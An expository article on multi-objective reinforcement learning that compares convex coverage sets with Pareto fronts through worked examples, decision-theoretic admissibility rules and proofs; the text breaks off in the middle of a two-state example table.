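# Convex coverage sets and Pareto sets of policies in multi-objective reinforcement learning

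## Policies scored on several objectives, and the two sets of candidates

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with series of decisions judged on more than one objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a single number (the reward) after each one, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. In the multi-objective version, each action earns a list of numbers, one per objective. Two ways of behaving may then have no obvious ranking, for example if one is faster and the other cheaper. Until someone decides how much each objective counts, a designer can only narrow the options to a set of candidates.

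Researchers mostly use one of two sets of candidate policies. The Pareto front contains the policies that no other policy equals or beats on every objective while beating them on at least one. The convex coverage set is usually smaller. For every way of weighting the objectives, it contains at least one policy with the highest weighted total.

### From a commute to a value vector

A journey across town can illustrate the basic terms, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) includes one among its opening examples. The state is the traveller's situation at a given moment, such as being at home at eight o'clock or on a platform with the train ten minutes late. An action is what she does next, such as waiting, boarding or calling a taxi. The next state depends partly on the action and partly on luck. A policy is a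 rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, one policy is to wait for the train but take a taxi if the train is more than five minutes late.

Suppose the traveller cares about minutes and euros. A 20-minute bus ride for 2 euros earns the reward vector (−20, −2), with minus signs because she wants less of both. The ten-minute walk afterwards earns (−10, 0). Their sum, (−30, −2), is the return. In tasks with no fixed end, the sum could grow without limit, so researchers usually multiply a reward that comes $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the walk would count for −9 minutes and the discounted return would be (−29, −2).

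Buses run late, so the return differs from one morning to the next. The value vector of a policy $\pi$ is the average:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the first reward vector the traveller earns, $\mathbf{r}_2$ the second and so on, and $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, discount factor, starting probabilities and reward vectors together make up a multi-objective Markov decision process.

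If the bus has the value vector (−30, −2) and a taxi (−15, −20), neither is better until somebody says what a minute is worth. The simplest way to say so is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}$$

The weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The ratio of two weights sets the exchange rate between their objectives. With weights of 0.2 on minutes and 0.8 on euros, a minute is worth 0.25 euros, and the bus scores higher than the taxi (−7.6 against −19). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a minute is worth 1.50 euros, and the taxi scores higher (−17 against −18.8).

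Once someone fixes the weights, having several objectives causes little further difficulty. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that the weighting can move inside the average:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1})\right]$$

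A programmer can therefore use $\mathbf{w}$ to turn each reward into a single number as it arrives, then run any standard method. The sets of candidates matter when nobody can supply $\mathbf{w}$ in time.

### Why the weights may be missing

Sometimes the weights can be determined, but only shortly before a policy is needed. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on commuters' lost hours, and the price of pollution is set by the credits the operator must buy on an open market. But the price of credits changes every day, and replanning a complex network daily may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of plans in advance that includes a best plan for every possible price, then choose from the set once the day's price is known.

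In other cases nobody can state the weights. A new train line might make the same transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. One could estimate the loss of the view from the fall in nearby house prices, but Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. Hayes and colleagues also distrust weights chosen in advance, because outcomes need not change in proportion to them. An engineer who wants twice the power from a plant, for example, cannot simply double the reward for power.

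People in industry still make this complaint. Ceyhan (2026), of the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, writes in *ParetoChat* that differing scales and units make weights hard for business staff to interpret, and that tuning them can take many compute-intensive runs and still miss what the decision-maker wanted. This is a practitioner's account, not a measurement. He proposes a chat interface in which a language model translates plain requests into weights and other settings for the optimizer.

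Preferences also change. Hayes and colleagues note that governments order military equipment ten or fifteen years ahead, and the next government may want something else. With a stored set of policies, the new government can switch to another policy at once. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the same case for AI systems that get new users or whose users change their minds, since a system trained on one fixed reward would need retraining.

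Multiple objectives can also come from disagreement, on a committee or in a whole population. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) considers a health organization that can contact only some of its beneficiaries. One reward function favours older people and another favours people on low incomes, and the staff must find a policy that balances the two. Each entry of the value vector belongs to a stakeholder. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), each entry instead represents a human value. The paper assumes that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means but disagree on how much it matters. Its method sorts people into groups and learns one set of weights per group.

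The definitions below fit both constructions, but a weight measures how important a goal is to a person in one, and how important a person is to whoever decides in the other. Hayes and colleagues object to confusing the two ("Objectives are not agents"). Voting rules, for instance, are meant to balance people's interests, so letting speed and cost "vote" as if they were people may not give the traveller what she wants.

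### The definitions

Write $\Pi$ for the set of all policies that the designer allows. A policy $\pi'$ Pareto-dominates a policy $\pi$ if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \iff (\forall i:\; V_i^{\pi'} \geq V_i^{\pi}) \;\wedge\; (\exists i:\; V_i^{\pi'} > V_i^{\pi})$$

The Pareto front is what remains after the designer strikes out every dominated policy:

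$$PF(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{no } \pi' \in \Pi \text{ has } \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\}$$

Two policies with identical value vectors do not dominate each other, so the front can contain many duplicates. The smallest Pareto coverage sets contain one policy for each distinct value vector on the front.

The convex hull contains every policy that is best under some admissible weighting. "Admissible" means that nobody has ruled the weighting out, and unless stated otherwise all positive weights that add up to 1 are admissible:

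$$CH(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi \mid \exists \mathbf{w}\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \geq \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}\}$$

A convex coverage set is any part of the hull that still has a winner for every weighting:

$$CCS(\Pi) \subseteq CH(\Pi) \;\wedge\; \left(\forall \mathbf{w}\; \exists \pi \in CCS(\Pi)\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \geq \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}\right)$$

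A policy belongs to the convex hull if it is optimal, even if tied, under at least one weighting. A convex coverage set needs to include only one optimal policy for every weighting. So there is exactly one convex hull but there can be several convex coverage sets, and a policy missing from one of them may be just as good, at the relevant weights, as one that is included. Roijers and colleagues note that authors often use the two terms interchangeably, which does little harm when policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. If policies can choose actions at random, the hull can contain infinitely many policies while a finite coverage set still exists.

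Sources also differ on whether a convex coverage set must be minimal. Under the definition above, the entire hull is a convex coverage set, even though it can include more policies than needed. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), which trains truck-driving policies on safety, time and energy, uses the term only for the minimal subset. Roijers and colleagues consider the smallest set ideal, but acknowledge that it may be harder to find than one that is just smaller than the hull.

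Every policy on the hull is also on the Pareto front, because a dominated policy has a lower weighted sum than the policy that dominates it under every set of positive weights, and so is never optimal. A policy on the Pareto front may not be on the hull, however, so the choice of set depends on what one assumes about preferences. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts an axiomatic approach, which takes the Pareto front as the solution, with a utility-based approach, which derives the set from the preferences that users might have. If users will apply a weighted sum and only the weights are unknown, a convex coverage set is enough. If the designer knows only that more is better on each objective, the safe choice is the Pareto front, or one policy for each value vector on it.

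### Six options under every weight

A small example from decision theory shows the gap between the sets. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers six bets on a coin. Each pays one amount on heads and another on tails, and the bettor knows only that the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. The arithmetic stays the same if the two payoffs become the scores of two stakeholders and the probability of heads becomes the first stakeholder's weight, $w$, with $1-w$ left for the second. (Decision theorists call a bet E-admissible if it is best under at least one admissible probability, and maximal if no single alternative beats it under all of them.)

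| Option | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder | Weighted sum | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | $4w$ | $w$ from 2/3 to 3/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | $4 - 4w$ | $w$ up to 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | $2 + w$ | $w$ from 0.4 to 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | $3 - 2.5w$ | no $w$ |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | $2.35$ | no $w$ |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | $4.4w - 0.3$ | $w$ from 3/4 |

All six policies are on the Pareto front. Ordered from the first stakeholder's lowest score to the highest, they are policies 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 and 6. The second stakeholder's scores in that order are 4, 3, 2.35, 2, 0 and −0.3. These fall at every step, so any change of policy that helps one stakeholder hurts the other.

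As $w$ rises from 0 to 1, option 2 scores highest until $w = 0.4$, where option 3 ties it at 2.4. Option 3 then leads until $w = 2/3$, option 1 until $w = 3/4$, and option 6 from there on. Troffaes's own list ends with option 1 because his probability of heads goes no higher than 0.7, and option 6 leads only from 0.75. Options 4 and 5 never lead. At $w = 0.4$, option 5 scores 2.35, just 0.05 short of the lead. Option 4 is always at least 0.4 below the highest score.

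The convex coverage set is therefore options 1, 2, 3 and 6. No other selection is possible, because each of the four is the only option with the highest weighted sum over some range of weights. A seventh option with scores (1.8, 2.8) would create a choice. Nothing dominates it, and its weighted sum is $2.8 - w$, which ties with options 2 and 3 for the highest value, 2.4, at $w = 0.4$ and is below the highest at every other weight. That tie places it in the convex hull, but a convex coverage set can omit it. The stakeholders would then never see it, even if it were the one they would have agreed on.

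### Sliding a line across the scores

The result is easier to see on a graph with the first stakeholder's score on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. For a fixed $w$, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope $-w/(1-w)$. Lines further up and to the right have higher sums, so the best option is the last of the six points that the line touches as it moves in that direction with its slope fixed. Changing the weights changes the slope.

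At $w = 0.4$ the line has slope −2/3, the same as the segment from option 2 at (0, 4) to option 3 at (3, 2), so it leaves both points at the same time. A slightly flatter line touches option 2 last, and a slightly steeper one touches option 3 last. The best option changes in the same way at slopes of −2 and −3. Options 4 and 5 lie below the segment between options 2 and 3, in a dent in the front, so a line of any slope passes them before it reaches at least one of options 2 and 3.

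The term "convex hull" has a narrower meaning for policies than it does in geometry. In the picture, option 4 is a corner of the geometric convex hull of the six points because it sticks out at the lower left. But only negative weights would select it, and the convex hull of policies covers only the part of the outline that faces up and to the right.

Points on the Pareto front that some weighted sum can reach are called supported, and the others unsupported. Ceyhan observes that weighted sums generally recover only the supported ones. How much of the front they miss depends on its shape. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes the two extremes for problems in which lower scores are better. Varying the weights yields every point on a front that bulges towards the corner where all scores are low, but only the two ends of a front that curves away from that corner along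 its whole length (called "concave" in that convention). *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) reports a test on a concave front whose even compromise has both coordinates at about 0.562. As the weights changed, the point selected by the weighted sum jumped from one end of the front to the other, without landing on any point in between. Three other families of scoring formula did select points between the ends.

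Unsupported options can be good compromises. Of the original six, option 5 has the highest score for whichever stakeholder does worst, so the egalitarian rule that Kim and colleagues include among their welfare functions would choose it. If the second stakeholder must get at least 3 and the first gets as much as possible after that, the best choice is option 4. Roijers and colleagues give a mining example in which two sites yield one mineral each and a third yields both, but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site because it keeps two sets of clients partly satisfied, but it can fall outside the convex hull, in which case it would not earn the most at any pair of mineral prices.

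## Proofs about a single choice: which options some weighting makes best

Decision theorists reach the same two sets of candidates from problems like the coin bets above, where the unsettled numbers are probabilities. The chooser knows only that the probabilities of the states, such as heads and tails, lie in some set $\mathcal{M}$.

E-admissibility ("E" for expectation) keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in $\mathcal{M}$. Troffaes traces it to the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi. Maximality, whose main advocate is the statistician Peter Walley, is more lenient because it removes an option only if a single alternative beats it under every probability in $\mathcal{M}$. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, add that Leonard Savage defended a forerunner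 of E-admissibility in 1954, for groups that must decide together.

With stakeholders in place of states and a set $W$ of admissible weights in place of $\mathcal{M}$, the two rules become:

$$d \text{ is E-admissible} \iff \exists \mathbf{w} \in W\;\; \forall e:\;\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^d \geq \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^e$$

$$d \text{ is maximal} \iff \forall e\;\; \exists \mathbf{w} \in W:\;\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^d \geq \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^e$$

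The two lines differ only in the order of "there is" and "for all". Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, picture $\mathcal{M}$ as a committee of experts. An option is E-admissible if a single expert ranks it at least as high as every other option. It is maximal if, for each rival, some expert ranks it at least as high as that rival, and this expert can differ from rival to rival.

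Every E-admissible option is maximal. If a weighting $\mathbf{w}$ in $W$ makes $d$ best, no rival has a higher sum at $\mathbf{w}$, so none has a higher sum everywhere in $W$. The converse can fail with three options, but it holds with two, because a maximal $d$ then has only one rival, and any weighting in $W$ at which that rival's sum is not higher makes $d$ best.

### The match with the convex hull and the Pareto front

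If $W$ contains all positive weights that sum to 1, the definition of E-admissibility is identical to that of the convex hull of policies. A convex coverage set is a subset of the E-admissible options and can omit tied options, such as the seventh, (1.8, 2.8).

The proof that maximality gives the Pareto front is short. The vector $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{V}^e - \mathbf{V}^d$ lists what each stakeholder would gain from switching from an option $d$ to a rival $e$.

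- If $e$ Pareto-dominates $d$, then $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} > 0$ for every positive $\mathbf{w}$, so $d$ is not maximal.
- If some entry $z_i$ is negative, put almost all the weight on stakeholder $i$. The loss $w_i z_i$ then outweighs whatever the others gain, so $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} < 0$ for that weighting, and $e$ does not eliminate $d$.
- If $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{0}$, the two options tie everywhere and neither eliminates the other.

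So a rival eliminates $d$ exactly when it Pareto-dominates $d$.

The proof relies on strictly positive weights. If $W$ also contains weightings that give some stakeholders zero weight, a rival must be better for every stakeholder to win under all of $W$, because all the weight may be on a stakeholder who is indifferent between the two options. The maximal options then become the weakly Pareto optimal ones, a larger set. E-admissibility also becomes more lenient. For example, an option with scores (−1, 4) is worse than option 2, which scores (0, 4), but it ties for best when the first stakeholder's weight is zero.

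Troffaes avoids this by deleting dominated options before applying either rule. When zero weights are allowed, this deletion restores the Pareto front, but with three or more stakeholders it does not restore the hull. For example, none of the scores (1, 3, 0), (1, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1) dominates another, and all three tie when only the first stakeholder counts. But no positive weighting makes (1, 1, 1) best, because the average of the other two options' weighted sums is always higher.

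### Weights between 0.28 and 0.70

A committee may be able to rule out extreme weights without agreeing on a single weighting. To see how this affects the six options, we can read Troffaes's original bounds on the coin as bounds on the first stakeholder's weight $w$. Each option's weighted sum is linear in $w$, so if one option has a higher sum than another at both ends of the range, it has a higher sum throughout.

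| Option | Sum at $w = 0.28$ | Sum at $w = 0.70$ | Best somewhere in the range? | A rival ahead throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 2.80 | yes | no |
| 2 | 2.88 | 1.20 | yes | no |
| 3 | 2.28 | 2.70 | yes | no |
| 4 | 2.30 | 1.25 | no | option 5 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.93 | 2.78 | no | option 1 |

Options 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible, and options 1, 2, 3 and 5 are maximal. Option 5 is maximal because no single option beats it at every $w$. Option 2 is worse than option 5 at high $w$, and options 1 and 3 are worse than it at low $w$.

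Option 4 is only narrowly eliminated. Its sum, $3 - 2.5w$, is below 2.35 once $w$ exceeds 0.26, so it would have remained if the lower bound on $w$ were 0.25. Only option 5 eliminates it; option 3, for example, has a slightly lower sum than option 4 at $w = 0.28$. A designer who first discarded option 5 because no weighting makes it best, and then looked for maximal options among the rest, would have to keep option 4.

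Troffaes also considers a cautious rule that picks the option whose lowest sum over the range is highest. He proves that this option is always maximal. Here the rule picks option 5, whose sum never falls below 2.35, while option 3's sum falls to 2.28. So someone who might later apply the cautious rule to the original options cannot safely keep only the E-admissible ones.

### When a lottery is better for everyone

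Option 5 looks weaker once lotteries are available. Draw option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8, and the expected scores are

$$0.2\,(0, 4) + 0.8\,(3, 2) = (2.4,\; 2.4),$$

which is 0.05 more for each stakeholder than option 5's (2.35, 2.35). Troffaes takes this as a reason to doubt that option 5 is optimal. (For policies, the corresponding lottery is a mixture policy. Whether stakeholders should accept one is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

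The example is an instance of a general theorem. An option in a finite set is on the convex hull exactly when no lottery over the other options Pareto-dominates it.

One direction is easy. A lottery's weighted sum is the average of its options' weighted sums, so if $\mathbf{w}$ makes $d$ best, no lottery's weighted sum can exceed $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^d$. Since all the weights are positive, a lottery that dominated $d$ would have to exceed it. Therefore no lottery dominates $d$.

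For the other direction, one has to show that an option with no dominating lottery has a weighting in its favour. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, give a pair of linear programs that does the work. (A linear program looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations or inequalities, and standard software solves it.) Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the value vector of the option under test, and $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_{n-1}$ those of its rivals. For the question here, the first program is

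$$\text{find } \lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m \geq 1 \quad \text{with} \quad \boldsymbol{\lambda}\cdot(\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}_i) \geq 0 \text{ for every rival } i.$$

A solution, divided by its own total, is a positive weighting that makes the option best. Asking for numbers of at least 1 costs nothing, because one can scale any positive weights up. The second program is

$$\text{find } \alpha_i \geq 0,\; \beta_j \geq 0 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i(\mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{v}) \geq \boldsymbol{\beta} \;\text{ in every entry, and } \sum_j \beta_j \geq 1.$$

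They cannot both have solutions. If they did, multiplying the second inequality by $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ would give a left side of at most 0 and a right side of at least 1. It is harder to prove that at least one of them has a solution. This fact is a form of Farkas's lemma, which underlies the duality theory of linear programming.

Suppose no positive weighting makes the option best. Then the first program has no solution, so the second has one. Its $\alpha_i$ cannot all be zero, because the left side would then be zero while $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ has a positive entry. Dividing each $\alpha_i$ by their total turns them into probabilities, and the inequality then means that the lottery with these probabilities gives no stakeholder less than $\mathbf{v}$ and gives at least one of them more. This lottery dominates the option, which proves the theorem. For option 5, the numbers 2 for option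 2 and 8 for option 3 solve the second program, with a gain of 0.5 for each stakeholder. Dividing them by 10 gives back the lottery with chances of 0.2 and 0.8.

Schervish and colleagues also prove that the dominating lottery can always be built from options on the hull. By the same result, the options in a convex coverage set are enough to build it. So if stakeholders accept lotteries, a designer who has stored such a set can offer them something better than any option off the hull. They also lose nothing if the set leaves out an option on the hull. For example, the seventh option's scores (1.8, 2.8) are exactly those of a lottery with chances of 0.4 on option 2 and 0.6 on option 3.

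However, a lottery over good options can itself be bad. An even chance of options 1 and 2 gives (2, 2), which is worse than option 3's (3, 2). Jansen and colleagues prove that a lottery is E-admissible exactly when a single admissible weighting makes all the options in it best. Options 2 and 3 are both best at $w = 0.4$, and options 1 and 3 are both best at $w = 2/3$, but no admissible weighting makes options 1 and 2 both best.

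### How much computing each rule needs

The first of the two programs is also the practical test for whether an option is in the hull. Option 5 fails because it scores at least as high as option 3 only when $w \leq 0.35$ and at least as high as option 2 only when $w \geq 0.4125$, and no weight satisfies both. If only some weights are admissible, their bounds are added as further constraints.

Troffaes counts $n$ linear programs to test $n$ options for E-admissibility, one per option, each with a constraint for every other option. He counts $n^2 - n$ smaller programs to test them for maximality, one for each ordered pair. With six options, E-admissibility takes 6 programs and maximality takes 30. When all positive weights are admissible, the maximality test is a Pareto comparison of each pair and needs no linear programs.

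A quick first pass using interval dominance can shorten either job. It removes an option if the option's highest sum over the admissible weights is below some rival's lowest. This takes $2n$ programs and never removes a maximal option. In the restricted example it removes only option 4, whose highest sum is 2.30. A complete search for E-admissible lotteries takes much more computation. The algorithm that Troffaes describes can need as many as $n!$ programs, or 720 for six options, although the number falls sharply when few of the options are E-admissible by themselves.

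### An endpoint that no positive weighting selects

The lottery theorem holds for a finite list of options but can fail for a continuous choice. Suppose a share $s$ of a budget goes to the first stakeholder and the remaining $1 - s$ to the second, and their scores are $\sqrt{s}$ and $\sqrt{1-s}$. The squares of the scores add up to 1, so the possible outcomes trace a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If waste is allowed, the outcomes fill the quarter disc, which is convex, so lotteries add no new outcomes.

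The endpoint (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, because every other point gives the first stakeholder less. Yet no strictly positive weighting makes it best. At weights $w$ and $1-w$ the best point on the arc is

$$\frac{(w,\; 1-w)}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}},$$

and its second entry is above zero whenever $w$ is below 1. At $w = 0.9$ the second stakeholder still receives about 1.2 per cent of the budget, and at $w = 0.99$ about 0.01 per cent.

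This happens because the curve is steep at its end. If the first stakeholder gives up 0.005, the second gains about 0.1, or 20 times as much. If the first gives up 0.00005, the second gains about 0.01, or 200 times as much, and this ratio grows without limit closer to the end. Some small transfer is therefore worth making for any positive weight on the second stakeholder, however small. Such points are Pareto optimal but not "proper", the term *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) uses for the same limitation.

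So with infinitely many options, the Pareto front can be larger than the hull even when the set is convex. This gap is much less serious than the one at option 5. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell (1953) proved that in a closed convex set, positive weightings select points arbitrarily close to any Pareto optimal point. But with three or more stakeholders, a limit of such points need not be Pareto optimal. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a cone-shaped set in which positive weightings select points that approach a dominated one.

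### Several weighted sums in succession

The same four economists found an exact description. In *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024), they prove that a point of a closed convex set is Pareto optimal if and only if it survives a finite series of weighted sums. The first round keeps the points with the highest sum under one list of weights, the second round keeps the best of these under another list, and so on. Che and colleagues impose three conditions on the lists:

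- no weight is negative;
- each round gives positive weight to everyone who had it in the round before, and to at least one more stakeholder;
- in the last round, every stakeholder has positive weight.

For the endpoint (1, 0) of the quarter disc, the first round gives weight only to the first stakeholder, and that point alone has the highest score. The second round gives weight to both stakeholders, but only that point remains.

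The last condition matters when the first round ends in a tie. Suppose the first score, $x$, ranges from 0 to 1 and the second ranges from 0 to $1 + \sqrt{1 - x^2}$. All points from (1, 0) to (1, 1) give the first stakeholder the maximum score of 1, but only (1, 1) is Pareto optimal. A second round with positive weight on the second stakeholder selects that point.

No dominated point can survive. Suppose one did, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be a point that dominates it. No weight is negative, so $\mathbf{u}$ does at least as well in every round and survives too. But all weights are positive in the last round, so $\mathbf{u}$ has a strictly higher sum there, which contradicts the survival of the dominated point.

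The opposite direction takes more geometry. Every Pareto optimal point lies inside a flat piece of the boundary, which may be just the point itself. A known theorem shows that the set can be narrowed to that piece in finitely many steps, each of which maximizes a linear function over the points that remain. Each step lowers the dimension, so there are at most as many steps as stakeholders. Some of the functions may have negative coefficients. Che and colleagues remove these by adding a large multiple of the previous step's weights, which does not change the choice because all the remaining points tied on those weights.

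With three stakeholders, a simpler scheme in which separate groups take turns does not always work. In a counterexample from the 2020 draft, the first round has weights (1, 1, 0), and the second must still count at least one of the first two stakeholders, for instance with weights (2, 1, 1).

The series is equivalent to a single weighted sum in which some weights are infinitely smaller than others. So the outcomes that positive weights miss on a closed convex set give some stakeholders absolute priority. In the *Supplement to "'Near' Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima"* (2024), Che and colleagues show that one round of positive weights reaches every Pareto optimal point if the set is a polyhedron, a shape with finitely many flat sides. All lotteries over a finite list of options form a polyhedron, so the result agrees with the lottery theorem.

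Without lotteries, options 4 and 5 still cannot be selected this way. The six options alone are not a convex set, and only options 1, 2, 3 and 6 can score highest in the first round, whatever weights it uses, even if some are zero.

### Weight sets with a missing edge or a hole

E-admissibility and maximality usually select the same options when lotteries are allowed. Walley proved that they do when the set of options is convex and the set of weights is convex and closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. Schervish and colleagues extend this result to open convex weight sets, such as the set of all positive weights, as long as the options are lotteries over a finite list. They also show that the two rules can disagree if the weight set includes only part of its boundary.

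Their counterexample, put in terms of stakeholders, has three options with scores (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (1, 0, 0) and (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2). The first stakeholder's weight is at most 1/3. The second's is at most twice the first's, and can equal twice the first's only if the first's is above 0.2. The third option is never best under these weights. All three options would tie at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), but that weighting is on the part of the boundary that the last condition excludes.

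Even so, no lottery over the other two options beats the third under every admissible weighting. Any lottery that includes the second option does worse than the third at weightings just inside the missing part of the edge, and the first option alone only ties with the third along the part that remains. So the third option is maximal, whether or not lotteries are allowed, but it is not E-admissible.

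Few committees could say whether their set of weights includes such an edge, so the example matters mainly because it shows that pairwise comparisons give the same results with or without a single boundary point. A hole in the middle of the weight set matters more in practice. Decadt and colleagues work out admissible probabilities from choices a person has already made, and the resulting set may consist of separate pieces.

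Suppose a chairwoman rejects option 3 when only options 1, 2 and 3 of the six are on offer. Her weight on the first stakeholder must then be below 0.4, where option 2 is better than option 3, or above 2/3, where option 1 is. Decadt and colleagues' method runs the linear program once for each of these ranges. When all six options are available, options 1, 2 and 6 are E-admissible. But every option is still maximal, including option 3, because no single rival is better than it throughout both ranges. A rival that is better throughout both ranges must also be better in the gap between them, so excluding the gap doesn't change which options are maximal.

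### How far an option is from being best

Options 4 and 5 are both off the hull, but they are not equally poor. Jansen and colleagues propose a range of criteria between maximality and E-admissibility. An option is $E_\varepsilon$-admissible if we can choose an admissible weighting for each rival so that the option does at least as well as that rival under it, and any two of the chosen weightings are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. The distance between two weightings is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the same weighting must work against every rival, which is E-admissibility. With a large enough $\varepsilon$, the criterion becomes maximality. For a given $\varepsilon$, one linear program per option tests whether the option meets the criterion.

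Their example has four options, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 11/35), and a first weight between 0.3 and 0.8. The last two options are maximal but not E-admissible, and they tie under the cautious rule. The fourth passes at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, while the third fails at 0.3 and passes at 0.6, so Jansen and colleagues suggest the fourth may be preferable.

On Troffaes's list, option 5 matches or beats option 3 only at weights of at most 0.35, and option 2 only at weights of at least 0.4125. These bounds differ by 0.0625 for each stakeholder, or 0.125 in total, so option 5 passes when $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.125. Option 4 matches or beats option 5 only at weights of at most 0.26, and option 2 only at weights of at least 2/3, so its threshold is about 0.81 when all weights are admissible. If the weight is restricted to 0.28–0.70, option 4 fails at every $\varepsilon$ because option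 5 beats it throughout that range, which means it is not maximal.

(In passing, Jansen and colleagues remark that under complete ignorance every option that no other dominates is E-admissible. Option 5 is a counterexample, unless dominance by lotteries counts too.)

The scale measures how much the defenders disagree. It does not measure how much anyone loses by choosing the option. For that one can compute the smallest shortfall from the best weighted sum at any weighting:

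$$L(d) = \min_{\mathbf{w}}\, \max_{e}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{V}^e - \mathbf{V}^d).$$

Both options come closest to the best sum at $w = 0.4$, where option 5 is 0.05 short and option 4 is 0.4 short. Option 4's shortfall is $1 - 1.5w$ up to that weight, which decreases as $w$ rises. Beyond it, the shortfall is at least $3.5w - 1$, which increases with $w$. The minimum shortfalls are the same over the restricted range, since it contains 0.4.

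By linear programming duality, the smallest loss over all weights also equals the largest gain that a lottery can give every stakeholder at once. For option 5, this gain is 0.05, from the lottery with chances of 0.2 and 0.8. For option 4, a lottery with a 0.7 chance of option 2 and a 0.3 chance of option 3 gives (0.9, 3.4), which is 0.4 more for each stakeholder than (0.5, 3). At the end of the quarter disc, the loss stays positive but shrinks towards zero as $w$ approaches 1.

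The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two rivals score (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01), and a third option scores (0.995, 0.995). The third option does at least as well as the first rival only when the weight on the first objective is at most 0.25, and at least as well as the second only when that weight is at least 0.75, so $\varepsilon$ is 1. Yet at equal weights it scores only 0.005 less than the best option.

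## Proofs about sequential decisions: when random choice closes the gap

The two rules above apply to policies as they do to other options. But allowing stochastic policies adds random choices at every step, and these can replace a lottery over whole policies. A stochastic policy can then dominate a compromise that no weighted sum selects, even if that compromise is on the Pareto front of deterministic policies.

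### Two states and two actions

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, use a process with two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. Whatever the agent does, it has an even chance of being in either state at the next step. The discount factor is 0.5. Only the rewards depend on the action:

| State | Reward for $a_0$ | Reward for $a_1$ |
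|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| $s_1$ | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

Suppose the agent starts in $s_0$. The first step counts in full, and all later steps together count for $0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 1$, split evenly between the two states. A policy's value vector is therefore 1.5 times its average reward in $s_0$ plus 0.5 times its average reward in $s_1$. The four deterministic stationary policies score as follows, with $w$ again the weight on the first objective:

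| Action in $s_0$ | Action in $s_1$ | Value vector | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $a_1$ | (4, 8.5) | $w$ up to 1/6 |
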